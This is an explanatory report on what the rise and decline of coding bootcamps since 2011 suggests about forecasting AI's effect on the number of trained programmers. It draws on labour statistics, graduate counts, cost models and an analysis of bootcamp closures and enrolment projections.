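# What coding bootcamps teach about forecasting AI's effect on the supply of trained programmers

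## Coding bootcamps and the two prices of a skill

A coding bootcamp is an intensive programming course, usually three to six months long, that aims to take beginners straight to a first software job. The first bootcamps opened in 2011, and for about a decade they made it much cheaper and quicker to become a programmer. They are an obvious precedent for forecasting how artificial intelligence will change the number of trained programmers, but only a partial one, because AI also lowers a price that bootcamps hardly changed.

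### What a bootcamp is

The World Bank's *Coding Bootcamps*, a guide to such schools in developing countries, describes short courses with competitive admission, in which students learn by building projects and the syllabus follows what local employers currently want. The courses prepare students for junior work, such as building a simple website, a basic database or a small app. Thayer and Ko (2017), in *Barriers Faced by Coding Bootcamp Students*, counted only full-time, in-person courses outside universities. That definition is now outdated, since most schools later moved online and many courses came to carry a university's name. The broader definition is more useful for a forecast because online graduates compete for the same jobs.

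*High Level*, a guide from the bootcamp listing and review site Course Report, puts the average course at about 14 weeks and the average tuition at $14,142, with prices ranging from $3,500 to $30,000. Full-time classroom students work 40 to 80 hours a week. Nine in ten graduates learn "full-stack" web development, which covers the pages a visitor sees and the server and database behind them, and half the courses use JavaScript as the main language. Most schools also help with CVs, job applications and meeting employers. Much of this data dates from 2019 and 2020, when the industry was doing well.

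The typical bootcamp student is an adult changing careers. Course Report's average student has six or seven years of work experience and a bachelor's degree, and has never worked as a programmer. Women made up 43 per cent of bootcamp graduates in a survey that Thayer and Ko cite, compared with 16 per cent of computer science graduates. Several of Thayer and Ko's interviewees said gender was part of the reason they hadn't learned to program earlier, and one woman recalled that nobody had suggested it to her at college. Because career changers can return to their old careers or decide not to leave them, they are likely to react quickly to news about jobs.

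A computer science degree takes about four years and covers theory that a bootcamp mostly skips. The gap can show in job interviews. Thayer and Ko's interviewees described "whiteboarding", in which a candidate solves a problem by hand in front of the interviewer, often one about data structures and algorithms. Some interviewees had needed more practice at this than their school gave.

Bootcamps cover much of the same material as free online courses. The World Bank notes that they often build their technical content on well-known online courses and video tutorials. Students pay for a timetable, an instructor, classmates and help finding a job. Nineteen of the 26 people Thayer and Ko interviewed had also taken online courses. The information was already close to free when schools began charging more than $10,000 to teach it, which is one reason to doubt that an AI tutor will make learning to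 program cost almost nothing.

### From 2011 to 2026

The founders of one of the first coding bootcamps, Mike McGee and Neal Sales-Griffin, could not program at first. They spent about a year on books, tutorials and workshops before deciding to sell others a better way to learn, according to Hack Education's *Code Academy Teaching Chicago How to Build Web Apps* (2011). Their school held its first class on 3 October 2011, in space sublet from Groupon (Built In Chicago, *Happy Birthday Code Academy*). *The Starter League's co-founders step into the nonprofit world* (Rekdal, 2016) credits the school, later renamed Starter League, with helping to pioneer the bootcamp model. General Assembly, which became one of the market leaders, also began in 2011, as a shared office in New York.

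Dev Bootcamp followed in San Francisco in 2012. The education company Kaplan bought it in 2014, and Apollo Education Group, which ran the University of Phoenix, bought The Iron Yard the year after. In July 2017 both owners announced that they were closing their schools. Reuters' *Some Coding Boot Camps Stumble in a Crowded Field* (2017) described this first wave of closures. Even so, the staffing company Adecco bought General Assembly for $413 million in 2018, and 2U, which runs online programmes for universities, bought Trilogy Education for $750 million in 2019. In 2020 the pandemic pushed 84 per cent of schools entirely online.

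Postings for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022 (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026, *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*). A year later, Alchemy Code Lab in Oregon announced that it would close after losing more than half its enrolment (Powell, 2023, *Portland coding school Alchemy Code Lab closes*). Nemecek lists further closures and suspensions up to the end of 2024. 2U gave up its bootcamps that December. In 2025, Turing School and Lighthouse Labs closed, and a new law opened federal Pell grants to short courses from accredited providers, according to *2025 Year in Review* (2026) by McGee, who had co-founded the Chicago school. General Assembly turned to short AI courses in early 2026. By October, Launchpad Philly, which had taught teenagers and recent school-leavers to code since 2022, was rebuilding its curriculum around AI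 and project management (Redelmeier, 2026, *A program that taught Philly kids to code*).

### What the shorter route costs

The price of learning is everything a person gives up to acquire a skill: tuition, time and the earnings lost while studying. Comparisons between bootcamps and degrees usually cover only tuition. Fortune's *Is a coding bootcamp worth it*, for instance, notes that a whole bootcamp can cost less than one semester at a private university. For an adult with a job, though, lost earnings matter more than tuition.

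Graduates in Course Report's data reported a median pay rise of 56 per cent, or $25,000, which implies that they had earned roughly $44,600 a year before the course (25,000 ÷ 0.56). DigitalDefynd's *Bootcamp Market in the United States* (2026) puts average college tuition at $9,800 a year at four-year public institutions and $40,700 at private non-profit ones, but does not date those figures. The totals below are therefore only order-of-magnitude estimates, and they leave out living costs, grants and part-time work.

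| Route | Tuition | Lost earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootcamp, 14 weeks out of work | $14,142 | $12,019 | $26,161 |
| Bootcamp, a full year out of work | $14,142 | $44,643 | $58,785 |
| Second degree, two years, public college | $19,600 | $89,286 | $108,886 |
| First degree, four years, public college | $39,200 | $178,571 | $217,771 |
| First degree, four years, private college | $162,800 | $178,571 | $341,371 |

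Four years at a public college cost about eight times as much as 14 weeks at a bootcamp, and four years at a private one about thirteen times as much. Bootcamps are cheaper mainly because they are shorter. Compared with a public college, about 87 per cent of the saving is earnings that the student did not have to give up.

Fourteen weeks is optimistic, though. Thayer and Ko found that changing careers could take a year or more, even though the courses lasted three to six months, because people studied beforehand, built portfolios afterwards and then had to find work. Three of their interviewees attended more than one bootcamp. One graduate told Reuters she had spent $25,000 on courses at two schools and then needed six months to find a job. Many students also had a degree already, so their alternative may have been a second degree in perhaps two years. That degree would cost a little under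 twice as much as a year-long switch through a bootcamp. The advantage of bootcamps probably varied widely between students, but it was large enough to attract people who would never have gone back to college for four years.

The same sum limits how much AI can lower the price of learning. A free AI tutor that completely replaced the school would remove the $14,142 in tuition but not the lost earnings. To lower the price much further, AI would have to shorten the time between a person's last paycheck from the old job and the first from the new one.

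### Cheaper learning and cheaper work

The price of the work is what a buyer pays to get a task done, whether a person or software does it. Bootcamps changed this price only indirectly, by adding people who could do the task, while AI changes it directly by doing the task itself. Hollingsworth and Forster report that Microsoft, Meta and Google now use AI to write a larger share of their code. A manager who can get a small feature from a model has less reason to pay a beginner for it.

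*A New Chapter in Tech Training at 2U* (Norden, 2024), the statement with which 2U ended its bootcamps, covers both prices. Norden, then the company's interim chief executive, wrote that demand for entry-level technology roles had fallen, and that shorter courses and generative AI had made the skills for those roles easier to acquire. Norden did not blame AI for the fall in demand, and instead mentioned a larger pool of experienced people looking for work. 2U had an interest in how it explained leaving the business, but it was a large seller of bootcamps and it reported both pressures at once.

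It is much less certain that AI makes learning cheaper than that it makes the work cheaper. 2U replaced courses of 12 to 24 weeks with ones of six to 12 weeks, according to Higher Ed Dive. General Assembly's new sequence of four AI courses takes 128 hours, compared with about 420 for its bootcamp. But the sequence tends to attract working professionals who want to add a skill, its chief business officer explained in *Why General Assembly Is Rethinking Bootcamps for 2026 and Beyond* (Eggleston, 2026). Because the sequence has a different aim from the bootcamp, the drop in hours is weak evidence about the price of becoming a programmer. *March 2026 Bootcamp News Roundup* (McGee, 2026) mentions new research that raises questions about how AI affects what students learn.

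If AI takes over the tasks that beginners used to do, newcomers will have to know more before anyone will pay for their work. Jack Zemke, a recent graduate whom Hollingsworth and Forster interviewed, said employers expect a new hire to "jump in and kind of operate on the frontier". The training needed for a first job could then become more expensive even as each separate skill became cheaper to learn.

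A small model shows why the two prices need separate treatment. Suppose that the number of people, in thousands, who train and look for a first programming job each year is *w* − 30 − *c*. Here *w* is the starting salary in thousands of dollars, and *c* is the price of learning, spread over the years in which it has to pay for itself. The 30 is the salary at which nobody would switch even if training were free. Employers hire *A* − *w* thousand beginners, where *A* measures how much they need them. Pay settles where the two numbers are equal:

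*w* = (*A* + 30 + *c*) / 2, and the number of entrants is (*A* − 30 − *c*) / 2.

Cheaper learning lowers *c*. A cheaper substitute for beginners' work lowers *A*. With invented starting values the results are these:

| Case | *c* | *A* | Starting salary | Entrants per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 110 | $80,000 | 30,000 |
| Cheaper learning | 10 | 110 | $75,000 | 35,000 |
| Cheaper substitute | 20 | 90 | $70,000 | 20,000 |
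| Both | 10 | 90 | $65,000 | 25,000 |

Pay falls in every case, so a forecaster who watched only salaries could not tell a training boom from a collapse in demand. The number of entrants distinguishes the two, because it rises when learning gets cheaper and falls when a substitute gets cheaper. When both happen, the larger change determines whether the number rises or falls. If *A* had fallen only to 100 in the last row, the number of entrants would have stayed at 30,000, with pay at $70,000.

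Recent news looks more like the third row than the second. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) reports that hiring of entry-level developers has slowed and college enrolment in computer science is falling. This suggests weaker demand but doesn't show what weakened it. When Alchemy Code Lab's enrolment halved, its chief executive spoke of economic uncertainty and news of layoffs.

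Actual salaries also adjust more slowly than those in the model, so part of the shock takes the form of unemployment. Hollingsworth and Forster put unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1 per cent, and attribute it partly to the huge numbers who enrolled during the boom.

### Elasticity, stock, flow and signal

The third row of the table rests on an assumption about demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose AI halves the programmer's time in each piece of software, and the price halves with it. If customers then buy twice as much software, programmers have as much work as before. When time and price both fall by one per cent, programmers' total work changes by about the elasticity minus one, in per cent. An elasticity of 0.4 means about 0.6 per cent less work, and one of 1.5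 means about half a per cent more. So AI could in principle raise the need for programmers, and *A* with it, but beginners would gain only if some of the extra work went to them rather than to experienced colleagues or AI.

Forecasters must also specify whether they are predicting a stock, the number of programmers at a given date, or a flow, the number who enter or leave in a year. Suppose a country has a million programmers, with 40,000 leaving and 50,000 arriving each year. If arrivals fell by half, to 25,000, the stock would shrink by 15,000, or 1.5 per cent, in a year. The drop in arrivals would badly hurt programming schools, but an employer looking for experienced staff might not notice it for years.

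People who complete a course still have to convince an employer that they can program before anyone will pay them to do it. Employers infer ability from signals, which are facts about an applicant such as a degree or a portfolio of finished projects. Several of Thayer and Ko's interviewees felt that employers looked down on bootcamp certificates. One had expected the certificate to prove that he or she was ready for an entry-level job, as a nursing qualification does, and found that it did not. Lowering the price of learning may therefore increase the number of people who can program more than it increases the number whom employers will hire.

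With these terms in place, the forecast runs in eight steps:

1. Choose which supply of programmers to forecast, and estimate where it would have gone without AI.
2. Measure how fast training schools open and close.
3. Allow for the delay between a student's choice of course and that student's search for work.
4. Estimate what a short course adds to a person's chances of a job.
5. Judge the schools' placement claims and the worth of their certificates.
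6. Separate AI from the other causes of weak junior hiring.
7. Decide which lessons from bootcamps carry over to AI.
8. Put the pieces together in numbers.

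## Choosing which supply to forecast and setting a baseline

"The supply of trained programmers" can mean at least four things: the number of people who work as software developers, who are able to do the job, who enter the field each year, or who can produce working software with AI's help. AI could raise one of these numbers while lowering another, so a forecaster has to choose one before looking for data.

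### Four meanings of supply

Employed developers are the easiest to count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, a page of the US government's careers handbook, gives 1,717,800 software developer jobs in 2025. The agency also reports pay and projects employment ten years ahead. But the number of jobs depends on demand as much as on supply. If companies laid off 100,000 developers, the count would fall by 100,000, even though just as many people would know how to program.

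The number of people able to do the job is closest to the ordinary sense of "trained", and it matters most to a country that wants to expand its software industry quickly. No simple count exists, and the number of people with computing degrees is a poor substitute. Data USA's *Other Computer & Information Sciences*, on a site that republishes government data, lists 2.44 million computing graduates in the workforce in 2023. Only 24.1 per cent of them, or about 588,000, worked as software developers. Many developers have degrees in other fields. Data USA's *Software developers* lists 628,261 with computing degrees in 2024, 484,509 with engineering degrees and 155,971 with business degrees. Computing graduates made up only about 36 per cent of the developers who had at least a bachelor's degree.

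Bootcamps changed the supply of new entrants, and AI's effect on training should appear there first. Universities and schools need to know the number of entrants to plan next year's intake, as do employers who plan far enough ahead. Hollingsworth and Forster quote Tracy Camp, who runs the Computing Research Association, warning that companies that don't hire beginners now will lack mid-career staff in a few years. But an "entrant" can be someone who finishes a course or someone who starts a job. Degree counts measure people finishing courses. The nearest official figure for people starting jobs is the 106,100 openings a year that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects for developers and software testers together, many of them to replace people who leave.

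The broadest meaning of supply covers everyone who can get working software out of an AI system. It matters to anyone who buys software and doesn't care who wrote it. Occupational statistics can't measure this supply because they classify people by job, so an accountant who builds an invoicing tool with AI is still counted as an accountant. The count would also depend on what "working" means, since a form that runs once on a laptop is much easier to build than a payment system that runs for years. A useful count would probably need its own survey, in which a sample of adults tried to build the same small program each year with whatever tools they liked.

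Suppose AI enables two million office workers to build small tools, and employers respond by cutting developer jobs by a tenth. The supply of programmers has risen by two million if it means people who can build software, but fallen by about 170,000 if it means employed developers. Forecasts go wrong when they switch between these meanings. A typical argument is that AI makes software easier to write, so there will be more programmers, so programmers' pay will fall. The premise is about people who can build things with AI, but the conclusion is about employed developers. The conclusion follows only if employers accept the office workers' tools in place of developers' work.

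A less obvious mistake is to treat growth in qualified people as growth in employment. According to Data USA, the number of computing graduates in the workforce grew by about 5 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Developer jobs grew by 1.4 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The years differ, but the gap is large enough that using the wrong rate would badly distort a ten-year projection.

For comparison with bootcamps, it is best to forecast new entrants and employed developers separately. Both have usable statistics, and one year's entrants add to the number of developers employed the next year.

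### Developers and programmers

Official US statistics treat "software developers" and "computer programmers" as different occupations. Developers analyse what users need, design the software and see that it keeps working. Programmers "write, modify, and test code and scripts", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*. In the bureau's handbook, developers design a program and programmers then write it, though some developers also write code. In many companies one person does both jobs and may be counted in either occupation, depending on their job title. Web developers are a third occupation, so some graduates of web development bootcamps are counted in neither of the other two.

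The distinction matters because the two occupations have moved in opposite directions. The number of programmers was falling long before generative AI. FRED's *Employed full time*, a household survey series, shows the number of full-time programmers falling from 689,000 in 2000 to 485,000 in 2007. Dice's *Programming Jobs Face Potential Decline* (2015) reported that the government forecast 8 per cent fewer programming jobs by 2024 and linked the decline to hiring in lower-wage countries. CareerExplorer gives a later forecast of a 7.2 per cent fall between 2016 and 2026, and an estimate of 294,900 programmers.

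By 2024 the official count was 121,200, or 59 per cent lower. The forecasters correctly predicted a fall but badly misjudged its size. Some of the fall may be relabelling, because the government revised its occupation list in 2018 and employers can call the same person a developer. Anyone who attributes the collapse of "programmer" jobs to AI is therefore relying on a series that had long been falling and whose definition is unstable.

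Even the current number of programmers varies by source. Data USA's *Computer programmers* gives 297,506 for 2024, about two and a half times the official employment figure. It uses census data, in which people describe their own jobs, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics relies largely on reports from employers. The same page reports average annual growth of −30.4 per cent from 2018, when the number was 427,639, but that is the total change over six years. The yearly rate is about −5.9 per cent.

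### A baseline for the United States

The most detailed recent degree counts come from the National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026), which the board prepares for the president and Congress. Eggleston's *2020 Coding Bootcamp Market Size Study* counted 18,027 bootcamp graduates in 2019. The table marks each count as a stock or a flow.

| Quantity | Figure | Year | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
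| Employed software developers | 1,717,800 | 2025 | Stock | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Developers' median pay | $135,980 | 2025 | Pay | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Employed computer programmers | 121,200 | 2024 | Stock | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Programmers' median pay | $100,390 | 2025 | Pay | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Computing graduates in the workforce | 2.44 million | 2023 | Stock | Data USA |
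| Computing bachelor's degrees | 114,078 | 2023 | Flow | National Science Board |
| Computing master's degrees | 77,223 | 2023 | Flow | National Science Board |
| Computing associate's degrees | 34,712 | 2023 | Flow | National Science Board |
| Bachelor's and master's degrees to temporary visa holders, included above | 56,610 | 2023 | Flow | National Science Board |
| Bootcamp graduates, US and Canada | 18,027 | 2019 | Flow | Eggleston |
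| Developers with "some college" | 149,463 | 2024 | Stock | Data USA |

Adding the flows together doesn't give the total number of entrants, because one person can earn an associate's, a bachelor's and a master's degree in turn, and most bootcamp students already have a degree in some field.

Skilled immigrants are partly hidden in the degree rows. Temporary visa holders earned 59.8 per cent of computing master's degrees in 2023, compared with 9.2 per cent of bachelor's degrees. Some of them left afterwards, and immigrants who trained abroad don't appear in US degree counts. For the stock, the closest figure in the board's tables is for science and engineering occupations, which include computing. About 27 per cent of those workers were born outside the United States and its territories. Visa policy could therefore change the number of entrants regardless of AI's effect. Graduates from abroad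 generally need an H-1B work visa to stay, and Hollingsworth and Forster report that the Trump administration wants to raise the visa's fee to more than $100,000.

Self-taught programmers are even harder to identify. The "some college" row is only a rough guide to their number, since it includes people who dropped out of computing degrees and people who went to bootcamps. It also misses anyone who taught themselves to program after earning a degree in another subject, such as history.

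The bootcamp figure is too broad because it includes Canada, where six schools had 943 graduates in 2017, according to Eggleston's *2018 Coding Bootcamp Market Size Study*. It is also too narrow, because it leaves out part-time courses, data science courses and anything run by an accredited university. Nor does it count the 20,432 people whom bootcamps trained through corporate partners in 2019, a group larger than the headline number, though many of them already had jobs with the partners. The 2020 study projects 24,975 graduates for that year, but the schools' projections tend to be too high. They expected 23,043 graduates in 2019, 28 per cent more than they produced.

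### Two misleading graduate counts

Hollingsworth and Forster write that the number of "recent" computer science and computer engineering graduates tripled in a decade, to about 362,000 in 2024. This is probably a stock of young people who graduated over several years. It is more than three times the number of computing bachelor's degrees awarded in 2023, and well above that year's total for all levels of computing degree, about 228,000. That total excludes computer engineering degrees, but they are unlikely to account for the difference. A forecaster who treated the 362,000 as one year's graduates would add 21 per cent to the number of employed developers every year, before subtracting anyone who left.

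The tripling may still be right. According to the National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026), the number of computing degrees awarded each year more than doubled at bachelor's level and more than tripled at master's level between 2014 and 2024.

The other number to avoid is 93,427. One of Eggleston's market studies gives it as the number of computer science graduates in 2017, and another gives the same number for 2018. It is an estimate based on the Taulbee Survey, which covers only departments that grant doctorates. The 2018 study assumed that the survey captured 26 per cent of all undergraduate computing degrees, a share taken from a comparison published in 2012, and scaled up the survey's count to match. The estimate is sensitive to that share, and at 30 per cent it would be about 81,000.

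Direct counts of computing degrees were available. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Degrees in computer and information sciences conferred by postsecondary institutions* gives yearly counts starting in 1964–65. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science has highest increase in bachelors earners* reports that 51,696 people earned computing bachelor's degrees in 2013–14 and 112,720 in 2022–23. If that number grew by the same percentage each year, it would have been about 67,000 in 2016–17 and 73,000 in 2017–18. Course Report's estimate was probably too high in both years, which made bootcamps look smaller relative to universities than they were.

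### What official projections can and can't provide

A baseline also needs a projection, and the obvious source is the government's ten-year employment projections. Projected growth for developers has fallen with each edition. The Business-Higher Education Forum's *What Occupational Trends and Jobs Are Expected to See the Most Growth* reported projected growth of 26 per cent by 2032. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then projected 17.9 per cent for 2023–33, and O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives 16 per cent for 2024–34. The latest figure, for 2025–35, is 10 per cent.

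The projected totals show the change better than the percentages. In its 2024–34 edition, the government projected 1,961,400 developers in 2034. In the new edition, it projects 1,892,600 in 2035, which is 68,800 fewer.

The projection for programmers is a reason to be cautious about such numbers. O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends* includes a national projection that the number of programmers would fall from 139,400 in 2023 to 126,000 in 2033. The official count for 2024 was already below 126,000, so the decline projected for a decade took about a year, unless part of the drop came from revisions to the data.

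The latest projection also already includes some effect of AI, since the Bureau expects strong demand for developers partly because companies will build more AI software. A forecaster who subtracted an AI effect from it would risk counting that effect twice. The 26 per cent projection has less of this problem, but the hiring boom that peaked in early 2022 probably raised it somewhat.

One way to handle this is to apply both growth rates to the 2025 stock. Growth of 10 per cent gives about 1.89 million developers in 2035, and growth of 26 per cent gives about 2.16 million. The lower half of that range seems the more plausible baseline without AI, given how far the boom has receded. The range spans about 270,000 developers, more than all the growth in the latest projection, so an AI effect of 50,000 or 100,000 jobs could easily go undetected.

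### Were bootcamps large enough to move pay?

Bootcamps are a useful precedent for wages only if they trained enough people to affect wages. If the number of computing bachelor's degrees grew steadily between the Clearinghouse figures, about 80,000 were awarded in 2018–19. Course Report's estimate of 93,427 can serve as an upper limit. The 18,027 people who graduated from bootcamps in 2019 equalled 19 to 23 per cent of the number of new degree holders, a substantial addition to the people looking for a first programming job.

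Bootcamp graduates were few compared with the developers already employed. One year's graduates equal about 1 per cent of today's 1.7 million developers, or slightly more of the smaller 2019 workforce. All the graduates from 2013 to 2019 total about 85,000, or 5 per cent of today's developers.

The demand elasticity gives a rough limit on the wage effect. If it is 1, employers will employ 5 per cent more developers only when pay is about 5 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. At 0.5 the reduction is about 10 per cent, and at 2 it is about 2.5 per cent. These figures assume that every graduate became a developer and that none would have become one without a bootcamp. If only half became developers because of a bootcamp, the reduction is roughly 1 to 5 per cent.

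An effect of that size would be hard to see in wage data. In the government's annual survey, developers' median pay rose 36 per cent, from $93,350 in May 2012 to $127,260 in May 2022, while consumer prices rose about 27 per cent. The median for all workers rose 33 per cent, from $34,750 to $46,310. Developers earned about 2.7 times as much as the typical worker in 2012, 2022 and 2025. Pay didn't collapse, but because demand for software was growing throughout, we can't tell from these figures what would have happened without bootcamps.

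Comparisons of pay across years have to use the same kind of average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software developers was the largest computer and mathematical occupation in May 2022* (2023) gives developers' mean pay as $132,930. Comparing that mean with the 2025 median of $135,980 suggests a rise of only 2 per cent in three years, whereas the median rose by about 7 per cent.

Neither Course Report's market studies nor the official wage series isolates the effect of bootcamps on pay. Any effect should be easiest to find in starting salaries, because bootcamp graduates were numerous among beginners. A simple comparison between cities could make bootcamps appear to raise wages, because schools tended to open where software companies were already hiring and paying well. In 2018 New York had 22 bootcamp courses, and San Francisco and Seattle had 13 each. The closure of Dev Bootcamp and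 The Iron Yard in 2017 offers a better test, because each school's owner shut all its campuses at once. If bootcamps had been holding down beginners' pay, it should have risen faster afterwards in the cities that lost a school than in similar cities that never had one.

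## Measuring how fast training schools open and close

Bootcamps can grow and shrink much faster than universities, so a change in the market for beginners should show up in them early. The main record of how quickly they grew and shrank comes from Course Report, which asked schools each year how many students had graduated. Its numbers depend on the accuracy of the schools' answers, and *Everything Old Is New Again* (Miltner, 2022) calls the site's relationship with the industry "blurry at best".

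### Graduates and the schools' own projections

| Year | In person | Online | Total | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2,178 | not counted | 2,178 | |
| 2014 | 6,740 | not counted | 6,740 | +209% |
| 2015 | 10,333 | not counted | 10,333 | +53% |
| 2016 | 15,077 | not counted | 15,077 | +46% |
| 2017 | 16,190 | 677 | 16,867 | +12% |
| 2018 | 13,407 | 2,022 | 15,429 | −9% |
| 2019 | 14,178 | 3,849 | 18,027 | +17% |
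| 2020 (projected) | 9,356 | 15,619 | 24,975 | +39% |

Bootcamp market studies twice widened the set of schools they counted. *2014 Coding Bootcamp Market Size Study* (Eggleston, 2014) counted only full-time, in-person schools in the United States. *2015 Bootcamp Market Size Study* (Eggleston, 2015) added Canada, which accounted for 480 of the 6,740 graduates in 2014. From 2017, the count also included online schools with live, full-time classes. Without the online schools, growth in 2017 was 7 per cent, so the boom was nearly over before the first large schools closed.

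The number of schools levelled off at about the same time. It rose from 33 in 2013 to 91 in 2016 (Eggleston, 2016, *2016 Coding Bootcamp Market Size Study*), and there were 95 in-person schools in 2018 and 96 in 2019. New schools also became rarer. In 2016, 17 of the 91 were too new to have had graduates the year before, but in 2018 and 2019 only six were. The 2018, 2019 and 2020 studies list seven, seven and eight closed schools. About one school in 13 was therefore closing each year before AI could do a beginner's work, and a forecaster should subtract that rate before attributing any closures to AI.

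Each study also asked the schools how many students they expected to graduate that year. The errors below are shares of the outcome.

| Year | Projected | Outcome | Error | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5,987 | 6,740 | −11% | Canada in the outcome only |
| 2015 | 16,056 | 10,333 | +55% | Same for both |
| 2016 | 17,966 | 15,077 | +19% | Same for both |
| 2017 | 22,949 | 16,190 | +42% | In person only, for both |
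| 2018 | 20,316 | 15,429 | +32% | Online included in both |
| 2019 | 23,043 | 18,027 | +28% | Online included in both |

Excluding the Canadian graduates removes most of the only underestimate, leaving an error of −4 per cent for 2014. The schools overestimated in every later year, by 35 per cent on average. Eggleston gives the 2019 error as 24 per cent, but that figure fits only the in-person schools.

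The schools made these forecasts, and misjudged the year, when it was already well under way. *2014 Programming Bootcamp Survey* (Eggleston and Jones, 2014) dates the first set 30 April, and several later studies describe the market as of 1 June. Most courses lasted about three months, so in June schools could still hope to fill classes that would finish by December, but many of the students they hoped for never enrolled.

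The projection was furthest off in 2018, when the schools expected 20 per cent growth and the number of graduates fell by 9 per cent. Of the 86 schools surveyed that year, 63 expected to grow. The closures of Dev Bootcamp and The Iron Yard can't explain the error, because Eggleston had already left both schools out of the projection.

The projection of 24,975 graduates for 2020 needs the same scepticism. If the schools again overestimated by 19 to 55 per cent, the true number was between about 16,000 and 21,000, so there may have been no growth. The pandemic makes this correction less reliable, since 47 per cent of schools reported higher demand because of it and 26 per cent reported lower demand. Miltner nevertheless cites the projection as a result, writing that the schools graduated almost 25,000 students in 2020.

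### Why a growing school could run out of money

A school with a campus pays for rent and instructors whether or not its classes fill. It also pays to recruit each student, and that cost tends to rise when more schools advertise to the same people. These costs leave little room for error, as a hypothetical campus shows.

Suppose the campus has room for 100 students a year, each paying $11,906, the average in-person tuition in 2018. The school spends $250,000 a year on rent, $400,000 on instructors and careers staff, and $150,000 on the campus's share of head office costs. Advertising and admissions cost another $2,000 per student. Each student contributes $9,906 towards fixed costs of $800,000, so the campus needs 81 students a year to break even.

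| Case | Students | Recruiting cost per student | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full campus | 100 | $2,000 | $190,600 profit |
| Campus 27 per cent below its target | 73 | $2,000 | $76,862 loss |
| Full campus, costlier recruiting | 100 | $4,000 | $9,400 loss |
| Full campus plus a new one with 60 students | 160 | $2,000 | $15,040 loss |
| Full online school, no rent | 100 | $2,000 | $440,600 profit |

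The 27 per cent in the second row is how far in-person schools fell short of their projection in 2018. A school that rented space and hired instructors based on such a projection could lose money with its classes nearly three-quarters full. In the fourth row, enrolment grows by 60 per cent and the profit disappears, because the second campus costs as much as the first but has fewer students. A chain that opened several campuses at once would need a lot of cash or very quick success in each city.

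The average course cost $9,900 and lasted 10.4 weeks in 2014. By 2020, it cost $14,142 and lasted 17.3 weeks. A classroom could hold five of the shorter courses in a year but only three of the longer ones. With 25 students in each class, the classroom's yearly revenue would have fallen from about $1.24 million to $1.06 million, even before inflation, while the school still paid for 52 weeks of rent and teaching.

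Some schools also took on the risk that their students wouldn't find work. Under an income share agreement, a student pays for training with a share of later earnings, so the school spends money now and gets it back only if the graduate is hired. If the full campus charged nothing up front and collected $17,000 from each graduate who found a suitable job, it would make $275,000 with 75 per cent of graduates placed and lose $150,000 with only half placed. A hiring slump can therefore bankrupt such a school before it deters any applicants. Eggleston listed 23 schools that offered these contracts in 2020.

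### The closures of 2017 and the search for other customers

Dev Bootcamp's explanation for closing fits the example of the invented campus well. In July 2017 the school said that enrolment was still growing, but that it could not "find a viable business model" that covered the daily costs of its campuses. A week later The Iron Yard, which had offered courses in 22 cities, announced that it would close after its summer classes. People familiar with the two schools told Reuters that they had higher costs than small independent schools and lacked the large reserves of some venture-backed competitors. By then investors had put more than $250 million into the industry, and the number of schools had more than doubled in three years, to nearly 100.

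Owners could change their minds quickly. Kaplan had owned Dev Bootcamp for about three years when it closed, and Apollo had owned The Iron Yard for about two. In the year after the closures, the number of in-person graduates across the industry fell by 17 per cent. It passed its 2017 level again in 2019, so other schools replaced the lost places within about two years. Demand for programmers grew throughout, so closures on this scale can happen without a collapse in demand.

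Many of the remaining schools turned to employers, which were cheaper to recruit than individual career changers because one contract can bring in dozens of students. Galvanize, a school based in Denver, had raised $63 million from investors and was training staff for companies such as IBM. It told Reuters that corporate training had grown from 10 per cent of its revenue to a third in six months. But twenty days later, Reuters' *This Coding School Plans to Cut 11% of its Workforce* (2017) reported that Galvanize was planning job cuts.

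RefactorU, a smaller school in Colorado, fared worse. It decided in December 2016 to run courses for other education providers, but those clients took so long to sign contracts that it ran short of cash. By April 2017 its founder had laid off all the staff.

For the industry as a whole, though, the shift was large. The *2019 Coding Bootcamp Market Size Study* (Eggleston, 2019) reports that schools trained 7,858 people through corporate partners in 2017 and 16,779 in 2018. Schools also predicted their corporate trainee numbers better than the numbers for their ordinary courses. Their corporate trainee projections were 1 per cent too low for 2018 and 10 per cent too high for 2019. They were much worse at predicting the number of corporate partners; they expected 995 for 2019 but reported 349.

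Online teaching removed the rent, which in the invented example cuts the number of students needed to break even from 81 to 56. It also made each school compete with schools everywhere else, which probably raised the cost of recruiting. Schools were leaving smaller markets even before the pandemic. Eggleston found courses in 86 US cities in June 2018 and in 71 a year later. Schools found it easier to move their teaching online than to find employers for their graduates. After the move in the spring of 2020, 59 per cent of schools told Course Report that their job placement rates had fallen because of the pandemic.

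### Counting graduates after 2020

The series could be extended with data from Career Karma, a company that matches people with bootcamps and takes payment from the schools. Its *State of the Bootcamp Market Report 2024* (2024) gives 65,909 graduates for 2023, more than three times Course Report's 18,027 for 2019. Most of that apparent growth could come from the change of source.

Course Report surveyed schools about full-time programming courses in two countries. Career Karma counted LinkedIn profiles of people from 128 "tech bootcamps", including schools of data science, cyber security and design, and it also accepts part-time and self-paced courses. Many of the graduates live in places Course Report never covered, such as London, Madrid and Kenya.

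Career Karma's breakdown can't be used to recover a US series because its figures conflict. It gives 23,674 graduates for the whole United States in 2024, but its table of leading states adds up to 55,591 for only 14 states. The labels also changed between editions. Career Karma's *2023 State of the Bootcamp Market Report* (2023) describes 58,756 people as US graduates of 2022, but the next edition uses the same number as the starting point for its international total.

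Career Karma's projection for 2024 is weaker still, because one assumption determines whether it shows growth or decline. The company collected its data on 15 November and found 34,588 people who had graduated that year. It assumed that these were roughly the first half of the year's graduates, since recent graduates might not have updated their profiles, and doubled the number to 69,176, a rise of 5 per cent. If the profiles had instead covered three-quarters of the year's graduates, the total would have been about 46,000, a fall of 30 per cent.

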